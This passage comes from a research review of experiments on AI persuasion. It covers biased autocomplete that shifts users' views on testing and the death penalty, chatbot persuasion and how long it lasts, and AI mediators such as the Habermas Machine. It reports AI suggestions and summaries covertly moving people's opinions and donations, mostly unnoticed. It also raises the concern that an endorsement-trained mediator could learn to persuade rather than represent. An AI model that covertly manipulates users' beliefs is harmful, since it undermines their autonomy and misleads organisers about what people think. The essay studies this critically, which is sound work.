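*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this work with two preregistered experiments. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing in a survey that included unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

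In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned left or right depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the tool suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right after.

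On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), people who wrote with the biased tool ended up an average of 0.45 points closer to its side than people who wrote without it. That could mean that 45 in every 100 people moved one step and the rest stayed where they were. In the second experiment, people with the tool moved towards its side from their own earlier ratings, while the control group did not shift, so neither the passing weeks nor writing about the topic unaided can explain the change.

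Writing in favour of higher tuition fees had also moved students by about half a point, but on a nine-point scale. Biased autocomplete had roughly twice the effect relative to the length of the scale, even though nobody told its users which side to take. But most of the students had firmly opposed higher fees, so they may have been harder to move.

About three-quarters of the people who had used the tool called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, also, only 30% of people who probably disagreed with the assistant noticed that it was one-sided, and only 10% of those who probably agreed with it did. Because so few people noticed the bias, a demand effect is an unlikely explanation. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions.

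### Reading the arguments and writing with them

People who wrote with autocomplete changed their attitudes more than people who read the same arguments as a list. Both groups wrote an essay, so thinking about testing for a few minutes cannot alone explain the difference. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the tool influenced people partly by leading them to put biased views into their own writing. In an earlier version of their paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, they concluded only that the information in the suggestions did not fully explain the influence.

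The earlier conclusion is safer because the two groups differed in more than what they wrote. People with the list read the arguments all at once before they began writing and could skim them, while people with the tool received suggestions mid-sentence, fitted to what they were already saying. The tool group may simply have paid more attention to the arguments.

Conversations with an AI can also persuade people more than a fixed text does, even when nobody is writing an essay. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), conversations changed opinions more than a 200-word AI-written message did, by 41% with one model and 52% with another. Participants typed replies, but nobody asked them to argue for the AI's side. The conversations probably contained more information than the message, so this comparison does not isolate the effect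 of interaction either. But it shows that autocomplete could have outperformed the list for reasons other than people writing the arguments themselves.

For a more direct test of the effect of writing, researchers could show two groups the same suggestions at the same moments but let only one group insert them. If both groups' attitudes shifted equally, putting the AI's words into one's own text would not matter much.

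The people who accepted no suggestions provide a rough version of this test. Dolan writes that attitudes shifted "even among" this group, roughly 30% of participants. But Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, said that attitudes shifted "even including" them, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* also says "including". This claim is weaker, because if the other 70% moved by 0.64 points and these 30% did not move at all, the average across everyone would still be about 0.45 points.

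If people who accepted no suggestions still shifted toward the assistant's position, then seeing the suggestions may be enough to change opinions, as Williams-Ceci suggests. But people chose whether to accept suggestions, and in the 2023 experiment those who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer. People who accept none therefore probably start further from its position, so comparing their final opinions with those of the whole control group could hide a real shift. Comparing each person's final opinion with their earlier one, as the second experiment allows, would be better.

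### How rejected suggestions affect an essay

Suggestions can influence what a writer writes even if she rejects all of them. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, asked 19 people to write about social media with a one-sided AI assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session. Many had stopped working out what they thought and instead judged whether they agreed with the suggestion on the screen. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to concentrate on the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Two people who disliked the opinion in the suggestions argued against it, and so wrote about topics the suggestions had raised.

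Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster, apparently because evaluating suggestions took up much of the time they saved. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with friends and family.

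People who saw suggestions on a topic were also more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for the suggested text people accepted. That correlation alone is hard to interpret because the assistant continued whatever people had already written, so someone who brought up loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, so differences in topics between the two groups must come from the assistants.

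This makes it harder to separate the effect of reading the suggestions from the effect of writing. A person who accepts no suggestions may still spend five minutes writing her own sentences about the harms of social media because the suggestions mentioned them. If she later thinks worse of social media, writing those sentences may have changed her mind.

### Three explanations for the same shift

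Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism, and named cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as possibilities. Biased scanning here would mean that writing brings one side's arguments to mind more easily.

Suppose Tom, who opposes votes at 16, writes his opening paragraph for the assembly with a tool that suggests text in favour of them. He types "Sixteen-year-olds" and accepts the continuation "can already work and pay tax". A few minutes later, he rates the proposal slightly higher than he did last month. The sentence may have clashed with his opinion and made him uncomfortable. He may have noticed himself giving a reason for votes at 16 and concluded that he was less opposed than he had thought. Or the point about tax may have been the first thing that came to mind when he answered. All three explanations predict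 a higher rating, so we cannot tell from the rating which is right. Whatever the explanation, the AI mediator would start from a paragraph that the writing tool had already influenced.

The failure of the warnings fits easier recall somewhat better than it fits dissonance or self-perception. If Tom knows that the tool is biased, he can explain his sentence by the tool's influence, much as Festinger and Carlsmith's students could explain their lie by the twenty dollars. That should weaken both dissonance and self-perception, but it would not make him forget the argument. This reasoning assumes that people applied the warning to their own sentences. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could reject or delete anything, and someone who feels this way may think that a warning about bias does not apply to the sentences she kept.

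Telling people about the bias afterwards did not reduce the shift either. The Swedish experiments with altered survey answers had left open whether people would return to their old opinions once they learned the truth. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested a less drastic disclosure. Their participants learned that the suggestions were biased, not that somebody had falsified their answers, so they could still think the arguments they had kept were good.

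Suspicion of bias does seem to protect people when they talk to an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in a three-round conversation, and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. People may find it easier to discount what a chatbot tells them than a sentence in their own essay. The warnings may also have differed in strength, so the contrast between the two studies is only suggestive.

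Jakesch and colleagues doubted that new arguments could explain the whole effect. They expected arguments to persuade people gradually, but posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. This early lean is weak evidence about attitudes, since the assistant's first suggestion could change the first sentence before the writer had changed her mind.

Researchers could test whether easier recall explains the shift by asking some participants to list three arguments for the other side just before the final rating. If the shift depends on which arguments come to mind, listing them should shrink it considerably. But people might also infer their opinion from having written the list, so a smaller shift would not be conclusive evidence that recall was the cause.

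### How long persuasion by an AI lasts

The 2023 and 2026 experiments did not measure whether the shift lasted beyond the session. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they found was probably temporary. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people talked to an AI and answered the same questions again later.

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people discussed British political issues with GPT-4o for about nine minutes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters, argued for ten policies in conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. The researchers later surveyed 2,782 of the participants again.

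Three papers from 2026 measured something other than opinions on policy. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Democrats talked to a chatbot for five minutes about how Republicans think about environmental policy, then rated how warmly they felt towards Republicans. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* compared a chatbot that tried to change moral judgments with a neutral one. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* tested whether reflective conversations could increase intellectual humility.

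| Study | What the researchers measured | Delay | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinions on political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI persuaders | Opinions on policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% (1.9 of 12.9 points) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), human persuaders | Opinions on policies | 5 to 10 months | 5% (0.4 of 7.3 points, not detectable) |
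| *Synthetic Contact with AI* | Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | About 21% |
| *Brief chatbot interactions* | Moral judgments | 2 weeks | No sign of fading |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | No sign of fading |

The two effects that did not fade provide little evidence about political opinions. The moral judgments came from only about 50 people, and the difference after two weeks was barely significant (p = 0.043). The humility study had 400 participants, but people can become humbler about their opinions without changing any of them.

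The large studies of policy opinions suggest that most of the effect disappears within a month but that a little can last much longer. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that when an effect is still present after five to ten months, it is hard to explain it as participants just saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

If the 0.45-point shift from autocomplete faded at the same rates, it would shrink to between 0.16 and 0.19 points after a month and about 0.06 after five to ten months. It might last longer, because people may remember arguments they wrote themselves better than arguments they heard, as Watts's 1967 experiment suggested. Or it might fade sooner, because a few suggested phrases contain less information than a conversation full of facts. People also use autocomplete every day, and none of these studies shows whether small shifts would add up.

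In the Swedish experiments, between 36% and 60% of the effect of an altered survey answer remained after one week. A similar share of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month, although participants knew that the arguments came from an AI. The topics and measures differed too much for a close comparison, but these results don't suggest that people must mistake a position for their own to keep it.

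### Putting one's name to an AI's words

When people use a text that an AI wrote for them, they may not feel that it is theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. This feeling could affect attitude change. If Anna regards a paragraph as the AI's work, she has less reason to infer her opinion from it or to feel responsible for what it argues, though she could still find its arguments convincing.

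*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text but did not publicly declare that an AI had written it. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but the pattern held even when the text was personalised for them. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar finding by Wasi and colleagues, whose participants were willing to claim authorship of text they did not feel they owned. Putting one's name on a text is therefore poor evidence of feeling ownership of it.

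People can also accept a text that overstates their opinion as an accurate account of it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants left it unchanged 77% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and about half of those times it was because the AI's version reflected their opinion better.

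On 100-point scales, readers who did not know about the AI rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident based on the AI-assisted paragraphs than based on the writers' own. Most writers said they did not want an AI to make their opinions seem more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group that this tends to happen, people edited no more often and liked the AI's version just as much.

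Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Participants in the study by Röttger and colleagues also wrote first, and most still accepted the AI's version without changes. Writing first may help people keep their own ideas, but it does not ensure that they will correct a draft that exaggerates them. Röttger and colleagues measured how writers appeared to others, so the study does not show whether the writers' own opinions moved towards the more extreme text.

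People may also forget which ideas came from the AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to come up with ideas for solving problems such as ocean plastic waste and to write a sentence about each idea, with or without a chatbot. A week later, the researchers asked participants who had come up with each idea. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than when the participant had done both. For example, if people were right 95% of the time about entirely their own work, they would be right about 49% of the time about these mixed cases. Participants also overestimated how well they remembered.

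These figures do not show how often people claimed the AI's ideas as their own or how often they credited the AI with theirs. But someone who claims an AI's argument as her own has formed, through ordinary forgetting, a false belief similar to the one the Swedish researchers created by altering survey answers. Researchers could test whether this matters by asking people, a week after they wrote with a biased assistant, for their opinion and the source of each argument. To establish cause and effect, they would also have to remind a randomly chosen half which arguments had come from the AI.

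## 2024 to 2026: Signing a group statement drafted by an AI

Most of the British adults in Röttger's study accepted an AI's version of their own paragraph unchanged. An AI mediator has a harder task because it must write one text for several people who disagree. The largest experiments on such a system used the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Many endorsed the machine's statements, and groups were less divided afterward.

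### From private paragraphs to an approved text

Most groups had five members, who never spoke to each other directly. In about an hour they dealt with three questions, such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. Each question went through the same steps:

1. Each member spent five minutes writing a private paragraph of opinion. These averaged 65 words and usually included reasons.
2. The machine drafted several group statements. Members rated how strongly they endorsed each one and how good its argument was, and then ranked them.
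3. The rankings decided which draft won, and each member wrote a private critique of it.
4. The machine used the critiques to write revised drafts, which members rated and ranked again.
5. Members chose between the winning first draft and the winning revised draft, and answered a short survey about whether their view had changed.

The machine uses two language models. One writes 16 candidate statements, and the other, called a reward model, predicts from each member's paragraph how that person would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, and the winner becomes a draft. The machine repeats the process when members need several drafts to compare. In a 2026 article on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues write that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements people endorsed.

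The researchers trained the reward model on earlier participants' rankings of statements they had just read. If a well-argued statement changed a reader's mind, she would have ranked it highly, and the model would have learned to favour similar statements. Her ranking would look the same as that of someone who had agreed all along. Nobody has shown that this happened often, but a system trained to win endorsement could learn to persuade people as well as represent them.

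Nobody signed a statement in these experiments, and the closest step was the endorsement rating, in which members said how far they personally agreed with a statement. Rankings and final choices are weaker evidence of agreement, because someone who dislikes both drafts still has to put one first.

### How far opinions moved

Members rated their positions on all three questions just before the first discussion and just after the last. Tessler and colleagues used these ratings to calculate each group's agreement, the gap between the share of members on one side and the share on the other. If four out of five members are in favour and one is against, agreement is 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average (8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 in three separate sets of groups). In the first set, the share of discussions with all members on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

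The average rise of eight points could come from only a few people changing sides. When a group of five is split three to two and one member of the minority changes sides, agreement rises from 20 points to 60. One such switch in every five discussions, or a net switch by about one person in 25, would produce the whole average rise. Others may have moved without crossing the midpoint. In the surveys after each discussion, members said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of cases and had not changed in 60.3%.

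Another 372 people wrote their own paragraphs and then rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in their groups fell by half a point, which could easily be chance. They had also written about the topic and answered the same questions twice, so neither writing nor repeating the questions can explain the eight-point rise. But the researchers recruited these people separately instead of randomly assigning participants to the two procedures, which weakens the comparison.

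The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. It met for an hour a week over three weeks and covered nine questions. On five of them, opinions across the assembly shifted in one direction.

| Proposal | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
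| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two. Opinions on Brexit, which people had been arguing about for years, did not change. The analysis was exploratory, and the assembly had no comparison group that held no discussion.

The asylum question shows why the timing of a poll matters. A statement in favour of easier entry would have contradicted the views of most assembly members before the session and matched those of a bare majority after it. Organisers who polled members only at the end could have concluded that the statement had reflected the members' views.

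### Signs that members were judging the text

Members were selective about the machine's statements. Across the three main sets of groups, they preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. This might have been because the revised version came last, or because people value something more after working on it. To test these explanations, Tessler and colleagues had 245 new participants write critiques and then compare revised statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. Both statements came after the same amount of work, but participants preferred the ones that used their critiques.

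That is good evidence that members noticed whether a text took account of their objections. But they might not have noticed if a text misrepresented the whole group, since each member saw only their own paragraph and critique.

The researchers also checked whether opinions followed the slant of the statements. They used a language model to convert each text into numbers, placed it on a line between "yes" and "no" to the question, and tested whether groups moved further towards the majority's side when more of their statements leaned that way. They found no relationship (p = 0.37). In the citizens' assembly, statements that leaned towards "yes" did not detectably move people towards "yes" either (p = 0.15). If members had just absorbed the position of whatever they read, both tests should have shown an effect.

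These tests could have missed a modest effect. The position scores are rough: the score of a member's paragraph had a correlation of 0.64 with that member's own rating. Imprecise measurement makes a real relationship look weaker. Most statements also could not have leaned far, because 96% of them fell within the range of opinions in the group. A slant that appeared in almost every statement would be especially hard to detect, because the method compares groups whose statements leaned more with those whose statements leaned less. A statement can also influence people through the considerations it includes or leaves out, even if its position is in the middle of the scale.

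In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and they usually felt they had influenced the outcome. Tessler and colleagues count this in favour of AI mediation. These responses show that the process felt fair, but most people who had written with a biased autocomplete tool also denied that it had influenced them.

### Signs that the process changed minds

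The more strongly members endorsed the final statement, the more closely their later positions followed the starting positions of others in their group. Tessler and colleagues take this to suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. One would also expect this pattern if endorsing a statement changed people's attitudes, whether through dissonance or self-perception.

But the same pattern would appear if endorsement had no effect. Suppose Anna and Tom read a draft in favour of votes at 16, and its point about political education convinces Anna but not Tom. Anna's view moves towards the group's as she reads, so she gives the draft a high endorsement. Tom's view doesn't change, so he gives it a low one. At the end of the session, the stronger endorser has moved further towards the group, even though Anna's view changed before she endorsed the draft.

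The side that began with more members also grew more often, in 29% to 32% of discussions, compared with 20% to 26% for the smaller side. If people were changing their minds at random, majorities should tend to shrink, because a group split four to one has four people who could leave the majority and only one who could join it.

Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 in the revised drafts. Opinion therefore moved towards the majority even though the final statements gave minorities more than their share of weight. Perhaps members could tell from a statement where most of the group stood, and moved towards that. However, the people who read each other's paragraphs could have worked out the same thing, and their groups did not converge.

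In the surveys, members said in 66.6% of cases that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. They reported no change of view in 60.3% of cases, so in at least 27% they both preferred the group's words and said their view had not changed. The machine may have put their opinion better than they had managed to in five minutes. Or their view may have changed without their noticing, as happened to Bem and McConnell's essay writers.

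### What the experiments did not vary

Everyone who read a group statement also rated how much they agreed with it, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of reading from the effect of endorsing. Researchers could separate them by asking a random half of the members to rate only how clearly each statement was written. If both halves changed their views equally, asking members to endorse the text would have had no additional effect.

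Members of the main groups also wrote critiques, while those who rated each other's paragraphs did not, so writing critiques could have caused some of the convergence. Another experiment makes this less likely. In 75 groups, nobody wrote critiques, and one person acted as a human mediator, who earned a cash bonus for writing a statement that the others preferred to the machine's. The machine won 56% of the time. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged in a similar way in the rounds that the human mediator won. Convergence therefore seems to need neither an AI nor critiques, although rounds in which an amateur beat the machine may have been unusual in other ways.

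Members never had to give reasons for supporting the statement. They explained their own opinions before they saw it and wrote objections or suggestions afterwards. In this respect they were more like the Swedish participants who only acknowledged an altered answer than those who explained it. Nobody has tested what happens when an assembly asks its members to write down why they agree with a group statement.

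The researchers did not give any group a deliberately slanted statement either. They could do so quite easily, because the machine already writes 16 candidates for each draft. They could randomly assign some groups the winning candidate and others a candidate that leaned towards one side, then tell members at the end. If endorsement fell sharply for the slanted statements, ratification would be working as a check. If members' attitudes moved towards the side the statements favoured, the statements would be persuading them. Both could happen at once, since members might refuse to endorse a text that had still shifted their opinions a little.

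Members gave their last ratings at the end of the session, roughly half an hour after discussing the first question and only minutes after discussing the third. Comparing the shifts on those two questions could give an early hint of whether the shifts fade. The citizens' assembly offered a better opportunity to test this, because the same people came back a week later to discuss other topics and could have rated the previous week's questions again.

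### What members mean when they endorse a statement

A person may endorse a group statement without believing all of it, although this discussion has so far treated endorsement as a statement of belief. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 article defines common ground more loosely, as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. A group member may also accept a statement because she thinks the process was fair, even though she disagrees with part of the text.

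This makes high endorsement easier to reach and harder to interpret. If Tom accepts a draft on votes at 16 only so the group can move on to the details, his signature is not evidence that he supports the proposal. In the Habermas Machine experiments, researchers avoided some of this ambiguity by asking people whether they personally agreed, but a real assembly might just ask members to approve the text.

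People may also approve a statement because it says very little. Tessler and colleagues warn that using the same method with very large groups may produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Nearly everyone could sign a text saying young people's voices matter, whatever they thought about votes at 16. This was not a problem in groups of five, as outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'.

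For larger groups, the researchers suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. Members could inspect the text at each level, which would give them a better chance of spotting where it departed from their views. They could also check and correct the reward model's predictions about them. If the model wrongly classed Tom as a mild supporter, he could tell the organisers before the prediction influenced the draft.

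Some critics think that aiming for agreement is a mistake. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an argument by Volpe (2025) that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for good discussion and did not think that discussion should be organised to produce it. Even if Volpe misreads Habermas, a system that aims for agreement scores equally well whether it describes an existing agreement or creates one. The same review cites Palomo Hernández (2025), who argues that choosing what to optimise already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for.

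### Discussions without a statement to endorse

Two studies from 2026 looked at groups whose members talked to each other but had no common text to approve. Goyal and colleagues analysed a 2021 online event where 617 people in 116 small groups discussed proposals on political reform, climate and the economy. A language model rated each of 6,232 contributions from 0 (against the proposal) to 2 (in favour). When a group's average contribution was one point more favourable, its average opinion shifted by an extra 1.60 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

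On a typical proposal, 28% of a group's members said nothing. Their opinions also shifted with the support that others voiced, by 1.19 points, so people did not have to state a position aloud to end up closer to it. The gap between 1.60 and 1.19 does not show whether speaking adds to the shift, because the 1.60 figure includes the silent members and both estimates are too uncertain.

The researchers also rated, on a five-point scale, how much speakers backed up their claims with examples or anecdotes. When this rating was one point higher, the shift associated with voiced support grew from 1.60 to about 2.07 points overall, and from 1.19 to about 2.10 among silent members. Raising new ideas made no detectable difference. Hearing well-supported reasons therefore seems to go with more opinion change, but these were other people's reasons, so the result provides little evidence about whether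 giving reasons persuades the person who gives them.

Goyal and colleagues caution that their study cannot establish causes. Participants gave their first ratings before they received briefing materials. If the briefing convinced most of a group, its members would voice more support, and even those who stayed silent would tend to end up more favourable, whether or not anything said in the group had influenced anyone.

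Their other main finding suggests a new way to examine group statements. In two larger events with control groups, deliberation changed the order of participants, from most opposed to most in favour, more than answering the survey twice did. This was true of 97% of the questions in one event and 93% in the other. Some initial sceptics must have ended up more in favour than some initial supporters. If every member moved the same proportion of the way towards a group statement, their order would stay the same. Tessler and colleagues have published the Habermas Machine data, so researchers could check whether group members moved evenly towards the text or reconsidered individually.

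In the second study, an experiment on AI-guided reflection by Li and colleagues, 13.8% of those who talked to the reflective chatbot changed sides (between for, neutral and against) before the group discussion, compared with 7.4% of those who wrote and 6.4% of those who watched a video. During the discussion, the distance between the two most extreme members of each three-person group shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video.

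Groups in all three conditions therefore converged without a statement to read or endorse. Regression to the mean probably contributed, since the measure starts from each group's most extreme answers and the experiment had no comparison group that skipped the discussion. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the drafted text caused all the convergence in the Habermas Machine experiments. Reading other people's paragraphs produced no convergence in those experiments, but a live exchange may have an effect that fixed paragraphs lack, because people can answer each other.

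If an assembly's members reflect with a chatbot before they see the mediator's draft, the organisers therefore need to collect ratings just before showing the draft. Otherwise, they may attribute the chatbot's effect to the draft. Li and colleagues took their last ratings straight after the discussion, so their results do not show whether any of these changes lasted.

### A facilitator that shifted donations

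People can be happy with an AI's role in a discussion without noticing how it influences the result. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss how to divide money between charities. Groups of three chatted by text for five minutes about three charities at a time, and then each member proposed a split. The researchers donated $7,200 based on these proposals, giving more weight to groups that agreed more.

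In the larger of two experiments, each of 225 groups had one discussion without help and two with different kinds of AI facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because it was already high. But people gave the Global Fund for Women an average of 5.5 percentage points less when a facilitator guided the discussion with questions and prompts, and 3.8 points less when it mainly summarised. With nine charities and two kinds of facilitator, a few differences could have arisen by chance, but these two (p < 0.001) would still be significant after correcting for 18 comparisons.

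The transcripts suggest how a summary could do this. Facilitators often repeated the splits members had proposed, including unusual ones, which may have made the unusual ones look like serious options. Nobody had instructed the facilitators to favour any charity. Participants still preferred the discussions with a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before.

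An AI mediator also summarises, and its summary is the text that members approve. If the summary prominently featured one member's unusual suggestion, the others might come to see it as common ground and sincerely endorse it. However, the charity experiment does not show that attitudes changed. Members had a reason to agree with each other, and someone who settles for a smaller donation to a charity may think as highly of that charity as before.

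### Evidence from weeks or months later

Experiments on conversations with a single chatbot have followed people for longer. If the eight-point rise in group agreement faded as fast as the effect of GPT-4o conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, about three points would be left after a month.

*Durable attitude change using active processing (2025)*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested a chatbot that argued about free trade and legal markets for kidneys. It measured attitudes immediately and after one, seven and eighteen weeks. Most of the changes remained after one week. At seven weeks, only the conversations built around stories still had an effect, but across all the conversations combined, some attitude change remained at eighteen weeks.

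*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken 1,968 people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could raise it. If a mediator's draft had a similar effect on Tom, he might still oppose votes at 16, but less firmly, and be more willing to sign the next draft. Organisers would miss this if they asked only whether he agreed, so they should also ask how certain he is.

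In most of these conversations the chatbot was trying to change people's minds, whereas a mediator is meant to describe what group members have in common. The mediator's effect might therefore be smaller, but it might also last longer, because people who have helped to write a text and know that others accept it may have more reason to stand by it. Finding out would require a follow-up of people who endorsed a group statement.

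A lasting change could still be good if people would have reached the same opinion after a careful discussion without AI. *DeliberationBench (2026)* offers a way to test this for chatbots, using policy proposals that people had already discussed in deliberative polls, which are organised discussions with balanced information and a survey before and after. The researchers randomly assigned new participants to discuss the same topics with one of six AI models or to a control group, then compared the changes in attitude with those from the polls. The same method would work for group statements. If statements drafted by an AI moved people in a different direction from the polls, organisers would have reason to suspect the drafts.

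### An invented assembly of 100 people

This example uses invented numbers to show how a follow-up poll can seem to confirm a statement that helped to produce the poll's result. An AI mediator drafts a statement for 100 people, of whom 60 already agree with it. All 60 sign. Of the other 40, 20 also sign, perhaps because they want to be cooperative or do not read it closely. Over the next month, 6 of these 20 come to agree with what they signed.

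| | People | Signatures | Agree a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed from the start | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Disagreed but signed | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| Disagreed and refused | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 66 |

The organisers announce that 80% of the assembly approved the statement. A sceptic points out that some people may have signed out of politeness, so the organisers run a private poll a month later and find that 66 people agree with the statement. They conclude that the mediator correctly identified what a clear majority thought.

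They are right about the majority, since 60 people did agree at the start. But the poll would have given the same result if all 66 had agreed from the start, so it cannot show that 6 of them disagreed with the statement when they signed it.

If the mediator had misread the group, the same 6 people could decide the outcome. Suppose only 45 members agreed at first, and again 20 of the others sign and 6 of those change their minds. The statement collects 65 signatures, and a private, delayed poll finds a majority of 51 in favour, even though most members disagreed with the text when the mediator wrote it.

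With a rating from before the draft, the organisers could see the rise from 60 to 66, or from 45 to 51. To find out whether signing caused it, they would also need a comparison group who only read the statement. If 60% of that group agreed a month later, compared with 66% of those asked to sign, the request to sign probably caused the difference.

An assembly of 100 is far too small for this test. Researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 66% in the follow-up poll alone. They would need fewer if they also used each person's earlier rating, or a finer scale than agree or disagree. Organisers of many small assemblies could also pool their results, provided they decide at random which members to ask for a signature.
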